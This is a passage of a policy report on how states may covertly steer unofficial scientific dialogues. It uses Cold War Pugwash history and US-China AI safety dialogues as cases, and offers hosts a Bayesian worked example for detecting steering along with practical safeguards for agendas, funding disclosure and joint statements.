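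Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of counter-intelligence, told a congressional committee that KGB officers had instructed their contacts to pay serious attention to the American anti-war movement. According to Time's *The KGB*, he also said that the US Peace Council, a communist front group, had helped to organise a huge protest in New York in June 1982 and had reportedly tried to keep criticism away from the Soviet Union. But he said that the KGB had not manipulated the movement "significantly". White House staff collected quotations from his testimony to support Reagan's claims of Soviet influence, and the quotations did show that Moscow was trying to influence the movement.

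O'Malley's testimony supports the claim that Soviet operations existed, but it gives no good reason to think they explain the size of the movement. Forsberg's proposal would have bound both the Soviet Union and the United States, and Americans had many reasons of their own to worry about nuclear war in 1982.

### Missile defence before the 1972 treaty

The best-known claim that influence also ran the other way concerns missile defence. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Many American physicists thought this was a mistake because an attacker could defeat the interceptors with relatively cheap decoys or extra warheads. They also thought a country that feared losing its power to retaliate would build more missiles, so defence on one side would speed up the arms race on both.

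Soviet leaders at first rejected the argument for limiting missile defences. When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin insisted that weapons meant to protect people could not be the problem. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. He used Russian archives and interviews with people on both sides. He concluded that foreign activists and scientists sometimes played a crucial part by bringing information and ideas into a closed society and strengthening those who favoured moderate responses. On this account, American physicists persuaded senior Soviet physicists, who had access to Soviet leaders and could present the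 argument to them as their own.

Soviet participants gave the same account. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group from 1964, listed the treaty in 1972 among six agreements that he thought came from Pugwash proposals. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a 1983 letter to American colleagues in which Soviet scientists credited American physicists with key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists, in the late 1960s, that missile defence was futile and counterproductive.

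Both witnesses had a motive for what they said. Millionshchikov was reporting to the Academy on fifteen years of his own group's work. The Soviet scientists wrote their letter after Reagan had announced a new missile defence programme, which Moscow opposed, and they wanted to know whether the Americans still believed their old argument. Reminding them that it had once persuaded Soviet physicists was a good way to get them to repeat it to Reagan.

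The archival evidence is also too thin to support the claim. While Evangelista was working on his book, he told an interviewer that there was less in the Soviet files than one might hope, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He later wrote for ISSF, an online forum on international security, that he had learned "something" of the impact of Pugwash from the Moscow archives. A reviewer in Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces* nevertheless found his argument powerful. Even the book's publisher acknowledges that many observers think the activists had a negligible effect.

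Both governments had reasons to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty apart from the unofficial talks. Interceptors were expensive and worked badly, and Soviet leaders had cause to fear an American system better than their own. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the talks may have made Soviet negotiators keener on broad limits. But it argues that they may not have been necessary, because ordinary bargaining might have led to much the same treaty. There is a fairly good case that the talks had some influence, since the American argument against missile defences reached senior Soviet physicists and Soviet policy changed, but how much they contributed is still a guess.

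### Western sponsorship and pressure

The United States also had covert channels. In 1950, the same year as the Stockholm Appeal, anti-communist intellectuals founded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which was based in Paris and supported conferences and magazines. The CIA secretly provided much of its money, which became public in the 1960s. Many of its writers would have opposed communism anyway, and many did not know about the CIA funding.

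In February 1963 *Encounter*, a magazine the CIA secretly funded, published an article about Pugwash by Wayland Young, the conferences' publicity officer. He could have written it without knowing about the CIA's role. A year earlier he had asked whether a Pugwash journal would face more political pressure if an American company published it.

In 1967, after the *New York Times* reported on the CIA's secret funding of private organisations, the American Pugwash group checked its accounts. Bernard Feld, the physicist who led the group, found that the CIA's front foundations had turned down its requests for money, and joked that the agency must have thought it "too unreliable or too ineffectual". Rabinowitch was less sure about the source of one $3,500 grant. The group had also turned away a would-be participant whom the CIA reportedly funded in full. Pauling claimed that Pugwash had taken $100,000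 from the agency, but he had no evidence.

Western officials and funders tried more open forms of influence. In 1960 the Ford Foundation wanted the American group to replace Rabinowitch with someone more "reliable" before it would pay for a conference, though it paid anyway. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at the next conference. The State Department sent no official representative, so that it could disown the results, but it "discreetly" briefed American participants. It also considered cutting off funds if the meetings kept producing anti-Western statements. American scientists could argue openly against these attempts to change the membership and wording of an unofficial dialogue, and several did, while a Soviet scientist who told the Academy that its instructions were mistaken would probably not have travelled again.

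### Pugwash and the AI dialogues

Much like Topchiev's delegation, Chinese participants need approval to travel and report when they return, and their employer may publicise the meeting. Nobody has published instructions for a Chinese delegation to an AI dialogue comparable to the Academy's twelve pages. This is limited evidence that none exist, because no comparable Chinese files are open. Dodd's staff did not have the Soviet instructions in 1961 either, and historians read them only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

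The differences are clearer in the joint statements. In 1957 Moscow's single demand was an immediate end to nuclear tests, which scientists could endorse in one sentence and many in the West already wanted. Moscow refused to let foreign inspectors check compliance on Soviet territory. The Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements asked for more outside checks than their government has accepted, and the statements leave out Beijing's complaints about chips. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing's newspapers attacked the idea, whereas the Soviet press had embraced Pugwash within weeks.

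The Soviet group at Pugwash included men close to the weapons programme, and Topchiev could put a proposal in front of Khrushchev. In AI, companies own the most capable models, and in China the engineers who build them may find it increasingly hard to travel. Professors such as Andrew Yao can advise officials, and scientists like him helped to bring about China's AI safety network, but they don't run the laboratories whose work worries them. So a Chinese official who steered a group of such scientists would gain less direct influence over the technology than Moscow could hope for in 1958, though the group's statement might be just as useful as publicity.

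By late 2026, AI had no equivalent of the World Peace Council. The joint initiative by Chinese scientific societies was public, and the covert posts about data centres had tiny audiences. AI dialogues are much more like Pugwash than the Council, and anyone who compares them with the Council has to identify a mass organisation and hidden direction behind them.

China took part in Pugwash too. Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist, attended the first conference and three of the next five. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), a chapter of Gordon Barrett's book on China's Cold War science diplomacy, covers these years. Another chapter is titled "A Scientific United Front at Home and Abroad". After the Moscow conference of 1960, as Beijing's quarrel with the Soviet Union deepened, the Chinese government stopped sending scientists. Chinese scientists did not return until 1985, but Zhou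 kept in touch with his foreign colleagues and acted as a go-between for some of their initiatives.

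## How hosts can detect steering

A host who suspects steering can usually point to something, such as a familiar phrase, a recurring subject or an awkward silence. But such a sign is not evidence of steering if it is just as common at meetings that no state is steering. The same applies to the presence of a united front office at a Chinese partner university.

Intelligence analysts have the same problem. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of his articles for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) writes that analysts tend to pick an explanation they like and gather evidence that fits it, although most of that evidence would fit other explanations too. He compares such evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends listing every reasonable explanation first, then asking how likely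 each piece of evidence would be under each one.

The four imagined participants from the opening section make a decent list of possibilities for a dialogue host. All four made the same remark about the UN, so hearing it barely helps the host tell them apart.

### A worked example

Nobody knows how often states steer AI dialogues, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a state steers 20 out of 100 meetings. A host then starts by assuming a 20% chance that any given meeting is steered.

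| What the host sees | Steered meetings (20) | Other meetings (80) | Chance of steering, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an official phrase | 16 (80%) | 48 (60%) | 16 of 64, or 25% |
| Several participants press the same off-topic demand | 10 (50%) | 4 (5%) | 10 of 14, or about 71% |

The official phrase is common at steered meetings but nearly as common at others, so hearing it raises the host's estimate of the probability of steering only from 20% to 25%. The off-topic demand is far better evidence, even though it is missing from half of the steered meetings, because it hardly ever happens without steering.

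Odds give the same result more quickly. With 20 steered meetings and 80 others, the starting odds that a meeting was steered are 1 to 4. The phrase is 1.33 times as common at steered meetings (80 divided by 60), and the demand is 10 times as common (50 divided by 5). Multiplying the starting odds by these figures gives 1.33 to 4 for the phrase and 10 to 4 for the demand, or probabilities of 25% and 71%.

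The 71% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of ordinary meetings include a joint complaint about chips. If the host had invited people from the chip industry, that share might be 20%. Then 16 ordinary meetings would include the complaint, and the chance that a meeting with the complaint was steered would be 10 in 26, or 38%. A host should therefore put the most effort into checking how often the complaint occurs without steering.

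Hosts can also learn from the absence of a warning sign. If nobody makes an off-topic demand, the meeting could be any of 10 steered meetings or 76 others, so the probability of steering falls to about 12%.

A host who sees both signs can multiply the odds by both figures, which gives 13.3 to 4, or 77%. This works only if the signs are independent, and often they aren't. Independence means that among steered meetings, and among the others, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more or less likely. Suppose the off-topic demand also appears in a written draft. Counting the draft as another tenfold sign would raise the chance of steering from 71% to 96%. But people who have argued for something aloud tend to write it down, whether or not they are being steered. If they do so at 80% of steered meetings and 50% of the others, the draft multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which raises the chance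 to 80%.

Five delegates from one university who use the same phrase are closer to one sign of steering than to five. Occasionally, two signs that are each fairly ordinary count for more together than separately, because they may almost never occur together by accident.

### What participants say

When several speakers use identical wording, someone may have instructed them, or they may share an employer, an interpreter or a textbook. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviews fifteen years of Track 1.5 talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts. In the early rounds, the Chinese participants arrived with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points", especially on Taiwan. Later, each side recited its position on Taiwan and moved on. Such a recital is nearly certain wherever Taiwan comes up, so hosts can learn little from it about the rest of the meeting.

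Identical wording from several speakers is stronger evidence of steering when the phrase is new and the speakers come from unrelated institutions. To check, a host can ask each speaker separately what the phrase would mean in practice. People who hold a view for their own reasons can usually explain it and tend to differ over details. Santoro and Gromoll found that small groups and role-playing exercises made the Chinese participants speak more freely, so these are good places to ask.

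Insistence on a clause unrelated to safety is probably the best of the seven signs, since a scientist there to discuss dangerous models has little reason to spend scarce drafting time on something else. But the speaker may think the subject is related. For example, a delegate could sincerely count American technology restrictions among the dangers of AI, as the minister of state security did in his September article. The host can ask how the clause relates to safety and offer to publish the point separately under the speaker's name. A speaker who mainly wants people to hear the argument may well accept, but one with orders to get it into the joint text probably can't, and may drop support for a safety clause in return.

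A host who looked for this sign at IDAIS would find little evidence of it, as the comparison of IDAIS statements with Chinese policy showed. The woman's request for Claude Mythos in Singapore would not count either, because she made it to a company, outside the sessions.

A participant's refusal to discuss their own country's conduct is almost no evidence of steering, because fear of trouble at home is enough to explain it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reviewed hundreds of statements by Chinese non-governmental organisations at the UN and found none that criticised China. If independent groups are as silent as state-run ones, hosts can't use silence to tell them apart.

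Changes in participants' behaviour can help a host detect steering. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegations at the nuclear talks began to contradict one another in front of the Americans. If participants who used to disagree openly all stopped in the same month, a host would have reason to ask what had changed in Beijing. A host can also check whether a silent participant has written critically for Chinese readers, or will discuss the technical failures of Chinese models over dinner.

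### Who attends and who pays

At the UN, China openly tries to influence who can attend. In *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations*, a report for the human rights group ISHR, Viana David (2025) counted 747 questions that China put to organisations applying for UN accreditation from 2020 to 2024. Any question postpones the application, and China often asks about wording on Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet. So when a Chinese partner objects to a guest at a dialogue, state pressure is a realistic explanation.

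A Chinese partner who objects to a participant may only be protecting himself. If a Taiwanese institute appears on the participant list under a name that Beijing rejects, his own university might refuse him permission to come. The host can offer to list everyone without affiliations. If he then drops the objection, it was about the label. If he still objects, and every replacement he proposes comes from bodies under the same ministry, the host has much more reason to be suspicious.

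Absences are harder to interpret. In May 2019, for the first time in years, no officers from China's missile force came to the nuclear talks in Hawaii. Santoro and Gromoll could not tell whether this was a protest against American sanctions or a problem with customs and immigration, though they thought the second more likely. Knowing whether the missing people had applied for visas would help, because a visa delay can't explain the absence of someone who never applied.

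Undisclosed sponsorship is the most serious sign of covert influence, though it is poor evidence of what the sponsor wanted. A participant may leave out a grant because everyone in the department has one, or because the money came through a foundation and he never learned where it came from. Before the meeting, hosts can ask all participants in writing who pays for their salary, travel and research, then compare the answers with annual accounts and the acknowledgements in their papers. An omission that the participant corrects at once is probably careless, but a false answer to a direct question is much harder to explain that way.

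Hosts who check only funding will miss most official ties. ICIJ examined 106 Chinese organisations with UN accreditation, including some from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Ten got more than half of their funding from the Chinese state, while 46 had leaders with government or Party posts.

### After the meeting

Differences between readouts at home and abroad can come from translation, an older draft or a hurried press officer as well as from duplicity. Hosts can check whether the differences all lean towards official policy. In the accounts of the London meeting, they don't. Tsinghua University's English account describes states as committing to "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese version of the statement than to the English one, so the writer may have worked from the Chinese text. The page names its correspondent, editor and reviewer, so a host who cared about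 the wording could ask them.

A readout that adds something nobody said is more worrying than one that leaves something out, because a short article must omit most of the discussion. If a readout reports an agreement, hosts can check a recording or their own notes to see whether anyone reached it.

Positions that shift with official policy are good evidence that politics affects a participant, but weaker evidence that anyone has given an instruction. Chinese experts at the nuclear talks once acknowledged a benefit of American protection of Japan and South Korea, which was that it kept those countries from building nuclear weapons. By the 2010s, as relations worsened, they opposed that protection. But the United States had also changed its policy by then, and an independent Chinese strategist could have reacted to that change as the government did.

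The dates help separate these explanations. An expert who changed position before the ministry did may have influenced it, or noticed the same facts sooner. An expert who changed position a week afterwards, adopted the ministry's exact wording and gave no new reason was probably following it, perhaps only out of caution. The host can also ask what changed the expert's mind.

### Checking affiliations and drafts

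ICIJ's reporters read each organisation's website in both English and Chinese, since the Chinese version sometimes revealed ties that the English one left out. They searched the Wayback Machine for deleted pages and the Chinese search engine Baidu for the organisations' Chinese names. They also read the organisations' annual reports and accounts, and their leaders' biographies on Party websites. Some Chinese sites opened only through a VPN or in a particular browser.

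Viana David also used the organisations' constitutions. These often promise to uphold Party leadership, but that promise is too common to mean much. The clause naming the supervising body is more useful because it shows who could give the organisation instructions. For example, the constitution of the China Foundation for Human Rights Development names the Party's Publicity Department.

Hosts can look up the supervising body of many Chinese associations in the civil affairs ministry's online register, and the owners of Chinese companies in the national company register. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute publishes a tracker of Chinese universities' military ties, and the US government publishes its Entity List. The US Justice Department's register of foreign agents covers people who lobby Americans on behalf of a foreign government. Joske's work on military researchers also showed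 the value of comparing the affiliation on a person's Chinese papers with the one on their English papers.

To compare drafts, a host needs every version of the joint statement, with its date, its original language and the name of whoever proposed each change. Someone who reads Chinese can then search for the new phrases in the Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and foreign ministry press conferences. They should also search the participants' earlier papers, Western scientists' statements and UN documents, since otherwise a common phrase could be mistaken for a sign of official influence. For example, a participant could have picked up "unilateral coercive measures" in Geneva, because the UN has an independent expert on that subject, even though the phrase sounds like Chinese diplomacy.

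Translation can make people seem to agree or disagree when they don't, so a participant who objects to a word may just understand it differently. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, that subtle mistranslations of Chinese documents have already misled Americans about Chinese AI policy. (Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum.) At the nuclear talks, the Chinese heard "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, and the two sides needed four or five years to agree on basic terms like that one.

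### Mistakes to expect

The most common mistake will probably be to confuse caution with state instruction, since both can make a participant evasive. Hosts should pay more attention to what participants push than to what they avoid, because caution alone rarely leads anyone to press a point. This rule can fail, since an official might instruct someone to stay silent.

Hosts may also find official ties that they selected for. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who are well connected to the groups they hope to influence, and they expect Chinese participants to be closer to government than American ones on average. If a host follows this advice and then learns that a participant advises a ministry, the tie is mostly evidence of how the host chose participants, not of steering.

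The choice of criteria can greatly change the result. Viana David judged nearly all of 106 China-based organisations to be state-organised, using indicators that include former officials among the leaders and a commitment to Party leadership in the statutes. ICIJ, with stricter rules on money and posts, flagged 59, and only 28 of those met two or more of its criteria. One criterion was making pro-China statements, and at least three of the 59 qualified on that alone, since at most 56 could have qualified through funding or leadership. Such statements are the weak evidence described at the start of this section, and a dialogue host who relied on them would flag sincere people.

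Viana David warns that a loose definition of a fake organisation could help authoritarian governments restrict real ones. A simpler danger is mistaken identity, because many Chinese people have the same name when it is written in the Latin alphabet. Before hosts match a guest to someone named on a Party website, they need the guest's name in Chinese characters, their employer and preferably their date of birth. A position the guest left ten years ago should count for less than a current one.

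Some steering will escape all these checks. Diplomats in Geneva told Viana David that Chinese state-run groups were easy to recognise because they praised everything, but the diplomats could not know how many subtler groups they had missed. The CIA chapter advises analysts to search systematically for deception before they rule it out, but this advice gives a host no reason to think deception more likely.

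### Western participants close to their governments

The Americans at the nuclear talks would have shown several of these signs. A Pentagon agency paid for almost all of the dialogue. The organisers consulted US officials beforehand about timing, substance and American "messaging priorities". The Americans also kept asking for official nuclear talks, warning that Washington might otherwise stop supporting the unofficial ones. This was steering by the definition used here, but it was not covert, because serving American officials took part and the Chinese knew what Washington wanted.

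Santoro was one of the organisers, Gromoll is a retired State Department official, and the same Pentagon agency sponsored their review. Their verdict that the dialogue was useful therefore needs some discounting, but they had no reason to invent the consultations. There is no comparable public account of how the Chinese delegation prepared, which doesn't mean that it prepared less.

The innocent explanations apply to Americans too. Senior American participants readily agreed in private that each country was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, but said no president could admit it publicly. A Chinese host who compared those remarks with Washington's official statements could easily suspect bad faith, although American domestic politics explained the difference. Early in the Trump administration, Washington stopped using the term "strategic stability", which American experts had spent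 years explaining to the Chinese. An American who then dropped the term might have been following orders, or might only have wanted officials at home to keep reading their work.

Hosts should give Western and Chinese guests the same form, which asks about government contracts, official briefings before the trip and payments from AI companies. They can also ask directly whether anyone in government suggested a question or a proposal. An American professor can usually answer that at little risk, unless a security clearance prevents it, while a Chinese professor may risk a great deal by answering. So if both decline, the American's refusal is stronger evidence of steering.

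## How hosts and participants can resist steering

Organisers of AI safety dialogues have had a handbook since October 2023, but it does not deal with steering. Guest and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which published it on the day IDAIS released its first statement. It draws on Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and manuals for Track II diplomats. It advises organisers to take money from foundations with no party allegiance and no reputation as hawks or doves. It also recommends that participants be free to use what they hear without revealing who said it, and that they look for the truth together instead of negotiating.

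The guide's summary warns that a dialogue could leave participants more excited about powerful AI than worried by it, damage the standing of people who care about safety, or spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems. It does not list state steering among these harms. The guide says that Chinese participants' closer government ties may limit what they can say, but that organisers should not exclude them for it. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a shorter brief, also concentrates on leaks.

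Some of this advice could even help a state steer a meeting. If nobody may reveal who proposed a sentence, participants can't tell which sentences came from a ministry. In a group that prides itself on seeking the truth together, asking where a sentence came from can seem rude.

### Guidance on foreign interference

Most of the newer official guidance relevant to steering is British and written for universities. The government's *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference*, published in February 2026, defines interference as a foreign state's attempt to affect a university's decisions in ways that are "deceptive, corrupt, coercive or criminal". It treats open attempts to persuade as a normal part of international relations. By this test, a consultant who hides his sponsor is interfering, but a retired ambassador who makes clear that she carries a message is not. The guidance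 lists hosting events among the decisions that states may try to influence, and technology governance among the subjects that make an academic a likely target.

Universities can also report suspicions through a direct route that the government announced in February, when the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, briefed leaders of more than 70 universities, according to the Department for Education's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* (2026). Since July 2025, Britain has also required people who act for foreign powers to register their political influence activities. The scheme's stricter tier covered only Russia and Iran when the February guidance came out. A consultant whom Beijing had directed to lobby a British minister would probably have to register under the general tier, but it is much less clear whether slipping a sentence into a scientists'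 statement would count.

American rules are less relevant to steering. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes measures against the transfer of technology to China, which would not stop anyone from steering a discussion. Britain gives hosts a good definition of interference, but they have to work out for themselves how to protect an agenda or a draft.

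### Before the meeting

Hosts probably gain most by inviting individuals instead of asking a Chinese institution to send a delegation. Officials can still refuse someone permission to travel, but they can't fill the seat with a person of their choice, as Moscow did with its Pugwash delegates. However, some seats will stay empty, and the Chinese partner may take offence. A ministry can also get round this by approving only the cautious invitees. A host can limit the damage by inviting more people than the meeting needs and refusing substitutes.

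Some American think tanks have refused such demands. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* (2019), a chapter of the volume from which Susan Shirk dissented, draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 institutions. Before China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke at one of them, the Chinese embassy asked for the guest list and then demanded that the think tank disinvite several people, which it refused to do. Another lost an offer to host Wang because it would not drop a Taiwanese speaker from a separate event. The analysts said that think tanks had rejected most such requests and that the events had usually gone ahead. People who gave way may have been less willing to tell an interviewer, so think tanks could have complied more often than the interviews suggest.

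Refusing is harder at a meeting in China. The same analysts said that Chinese institutions needed central government approval for the topics and foreign participants of any dialogue they hosted. One American moved an exchange programme out of the country because of the political atmosphere. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland as neutral ground. However, IDAIS scientists met senior Chinese officials at their gatherings in Beijing and Shanghai, and a host who never goes to China gives up much of that access.

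Screening guests for hidden ties may deter someone who would have to lie on a form, but it can fail even when everyone answers honestly. On 30 September 2026, MI5 told British universities to review their ties with a Chinese research institute, as Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reported. More than 100 academics linked to British institutions had unwittingly worked on projects funded through the China General Technology Research Institute, which MI5 says is closely connected to the Ministry of State Security (Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, a legal briefing). MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith because the connection was hidden. The projects were technical research, including some on AI, so this was not a case of steering. But those academics could have truthfully named their funder to a dialogue host without the host learning of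 the connection, so hosts also need to ask who is behind an unfamiliar funder.

Screening also drives people away. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) covered a University of Manchester report in which academics criticised the tighter rules. A dialogue is much less formal than a research contract, but a Chinese-born scientist who remembers the China Initiative might well decline an invitation that comes with a long questionnaire. A professional with a cover story would fill it in easily, so screening could remove independent people and keep the ones it was meant to catch. Asking everyone a few questions, and assuring them that declaring a tie will not lead to exclusion, would lose fewer independent people than a background check.

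Funding calls for similar openness, and the conditions attached to money matter more than the donor's name. The Hoover chapter describes grants from the China-United States Exchange Foundation, led by Hong Kong's former chief executive C. H. Tung. Two American analysts who used its money to work on books said Tung had not interfered. When another scholar asked for support, the foundation wanted half the contributors to be Chinese and wanted the right to review the manuscript before publication. The scholar refused and looked elsewhere. Publishing only the foundation's name would not have shown readers this difference, so the terms belong on the host's website too.

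The timing of disclosure matters as well. According to the same chapter, the think tank that invited Wang Huiyao in 2018 had planned to mention his Party affiliation at the event, but Senator Rubio complained first. Stating the affiliation on the invitation would have avoided the argument. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes a plainer omission, in which a climate institute at Berkeley left a co-host out of its press release after a US-Chinese dialogue. The co-host was a Chinese friendship association with links to the foreign ministry and the united front.

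Hosts can work openly with partners that have Party ties. The European Union paid for a series of exchanges between European and Chinese think tanks, and the European Policy Centre (2025), which ran them, names the Center for China and Globalization among its partners. Readers can see that one government paid and that a partner has Party ties, and can discount the results accordingly. However, some donors will refuse disclosure, and politicians will have a list of names to attack. A state can still avoid disclosure by paying through an intermediary.

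A narrow technical agenda leaves less room for slogans. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both governments also promised international cooperation, but in such broad terms that it was unclear whether they agreed on anything. It is therefore easier to recite a position in a session on "international cooperation" than in one on which dangerous capabilities a company should test for before it releases a model. Hosts should treat the list of overlaps as dated, because the American documents included a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

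A narrow agenda may leave out what the other side cares about, which in Track II is often chips, as the Geopolitechs writer found. If the host allows only the American subjects, the Chinese participants can fairly ask whether the Americans are steering the dialogue. A narrow agenda would also suit a Chinese official who wants to keep surveillance and censorship out of the discussion. One remedy is to give each side a session on a subject of its choice, which the other side may not veto. The host would lose some time to speeches about chips, but participants would know which side had chosen each subject.

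Participants should also know the official positions before they arrive. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says foreign participants need to know their Chinese counterparts' political mission and current talking points. A two-page note would be enough if it gave the main phrases in both languages and covered Washington's positions too. With it, a biologist could recognise "unilateral coercive measures" as an official phrase before signing a sentence that contains it. But participants might then treat anyone who uses a listed phrase as an agent, although a familiar phrase is poor evidence of steering. Delegates who expect the note can also choose different words.

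### During the meeting

A ministry can prepare general principles more easily than any other part of a discussion. In May 2024, American and Chinese experts on military AI met in Thailand, continuing a series of meetings that had run for several years. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes an American participant, a former senior official, who said his side had tried to move the Chinese experts "from principles to practice".

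They used invented countries such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one exercise, a country's weapon hits a plane and kills another country's pilot, and the first country says the algorithm went wrong. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. The Americans then worked on proposals for how a country would investigate such an accident, and how others could trust it to keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it.

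Discussing an invented scenario makes steering harder because a delegate's instructions are unlikely to cover the details. Someone told to support human control of AI still has to decide what the fictional Green-Land should disclose, to whom and how soon. Invented names also help Chinese or American participants criticise a government's conduct without criticising their own government. For a civilian dialogue, a host could describe a company whose model breaks into a foreign hospital's network, and ask each side when it would call the other.

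Good exercises take weeks to write, and realistic ones may involve secrets. Guest and colleagues also advise against dwelling on military uses, because this encourages people to think about rivalry. A state could still steer the discussion by helping to write the exercise, since the author decides which country is at fault. People from both sides should therefore write it together.

The only evidence that the method works comes from the American side. DefenseScoop interviewed the former official and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, before the meeting, and both believe in the format. The American team had also met Pentagon officials about its plans and was due to report back, so a Chinese participant might see the move to practical cases as an American agenda. If the Pentagon had asked for the move, it would count as steering under this report's definition, even if the Chinese side also benefited.

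Trade demands need their own place on the programme. If a delegate raises export controls during a session on incident reporting, the chair can move the point to a separate session or paper and make clear that neither text depends on the other. The digital economy dialogue of October 2025 similarly put semiconductors and AI in separate chapters. This lets delegates explain their grievances, but anyone who wants to use safety as a bargaining chip has to say so openly.

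The rule can be unfair. A proposal to cap the computing power used for training can't be separated from the question of who may buy chips, and a chair who rules chips out of order in that discussion has taken a side. Participants can also easily disguise a trade demand as a safety measure, for example by calling for the removal of "barriers to safety research". The chair can ask what the proposer would need to run a particular test. If a few hours on a rented server would be enough, export controls are probably not the obstacle.

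Private approaches to companies, like the request for Claude Mythos in Singapore, need a different rule. A host could allow participants to ask companies for access, data or technology only if they say on whose behalf they are asking and afterwards tell the host, who would keep a short note. With that note, Carnegie or Anthropic could at least have checked whether the woman in Singapore spoke for herself or for Beijing. Companies could also name one employee to answer all such requests, so that their researchers don't have to.

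But people come to these meetings partly for unrecorded conversations over dinner, and a host who asks for reports on them will hear fewer interesting things. Anyone can also avoid the rule by emailing their request the following week, though the rule would still protect the host because the request would no longer be part of the meeting.

Confidentiality is the most difficult choice. Without it, few participants could safely criticize their own side, whether a Chinese scientist disagreeing with Beijing or a former colleague of an American official admitting a weakness in American policy. But it lets a delegate acting on instructions press for particular wording without outsiders learning who wanted it. Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality reduces accountability, though they think it is worthwhile for this kind of dialogue.

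Confidentiality also hides a participant's words from journalists and voters much better than from Beijing. A Chinese scholar told one of the Hoover analysts that someone writes a report after every meeting between an American expert and a Chinese counterpart. Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could keep names from governments at all. Hosts should therefore not promise Chinese guests more than this limited protection. Small groups without colleagues from the same institution give somewhat better protection, because Chinese participants are often afraid to speak freely in front of their peers.

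A host can recover some accountability by recording what happens to the text without naming speakers. After the meeting, it could publish a list of the clauses that participants added, rejected or moved to a separate paper. Readers would learn, for example, that the group had refused a request for a clause on chips, but not who had made the request.

### After the meeting

The English and Chinese texts of the London statement give different numbers for the lives at stake. Two bilingual editors, one chosen by each side, could have caught this by reading the versions aloud to each other line by line before anyone signed. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Americans and Chinese had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print.

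Agreeing on every line may take more time than a three-day meeting allows, and it turns scientists into negotiators, which the guide was meant to avoid. It also protects only the statement, and a university press office can still write a misleading summary. The editors should therefore agree on a short summary as well and ask every institution to use it. If they can't agree on a term, they can print both definitions side by side, as the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary does.

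Participants also need a way to disagree without walking out. A host can let them sign only some sections or attach a note of their own, so that someone who slips a clause into the draft doesn't automatically get everyone's signature on it. But open dissent can be far riskier for a Chinese professor than for an American one. A line saying that "some participants did not support this paragraph" would protect the professor, who would still have to trust everyone in the room not to reveal who objected. A statement with that line under every paragraph would be of little use to a minister.

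A Chinese think tank claimed one of the Hoover analysts as its fellow and posted an article under her name that she had not written. The news agency Xinhua interviewed another analyst, whose views were negative, then drafted a favourable opinion piece in her name. She blocked it, and her institute now refuses interviews with the Chinese press unless there is a special reason.

A host can ask participants to agree in writing to each use of their name, photograph or quotation, and can publish its own pictures first. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those attendees who benefit from publicity, and telling the public that the list is incomplete. A partial list reduces the dialogue's credibility, since outsiders will wonder who else attended. A written agreement also can't bind a newspaper that didn't sign it. Scientists who meet officials should assume that someone will photograph them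 together.

Misuse of a statement needs a quick reply. MERICS advises European governments to announce the purpose of a meeting beforehand and again immediately afterwards, so that Beijing can't control how the meeting is portrayed. A dialogue host could do the same and decide in advance who will answer misquotations. One sentence would be enough to correct a Chinese diplomat who applied the Venice statement's words on AI safety to AI itself, or an American official who cited the Beijing statement in favour of chip controls.

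A public correction spreads the original claim and may embarrass a Chinese colleague whose university published it. A private message to the press office is usually a better first step, and some errors aren't worth even that. Hosts will miss most misuse in Chinese-language sources unless somebody searches Chinese newspapers and official speeches every few months.

A single host sees too little to recognise a campaign. Jargad (2025), in *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, recommends that Indian think tanks keep proper records of their exchanges with Chinese ones and coordinate with each other. Science Europe's *Research Security* (2025) describes a plan by European research funders to build a shared collection of cases and good practice. Brookings, Carnegie and the Safe AI Forum could compare the clauses people had asked them to add, without naming anyone. If the same unusual paragraph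 had come up at three dialogues in a month, that might be evidence of a campaign, or the same professor might have attended all three.

### Steering as the price of contact

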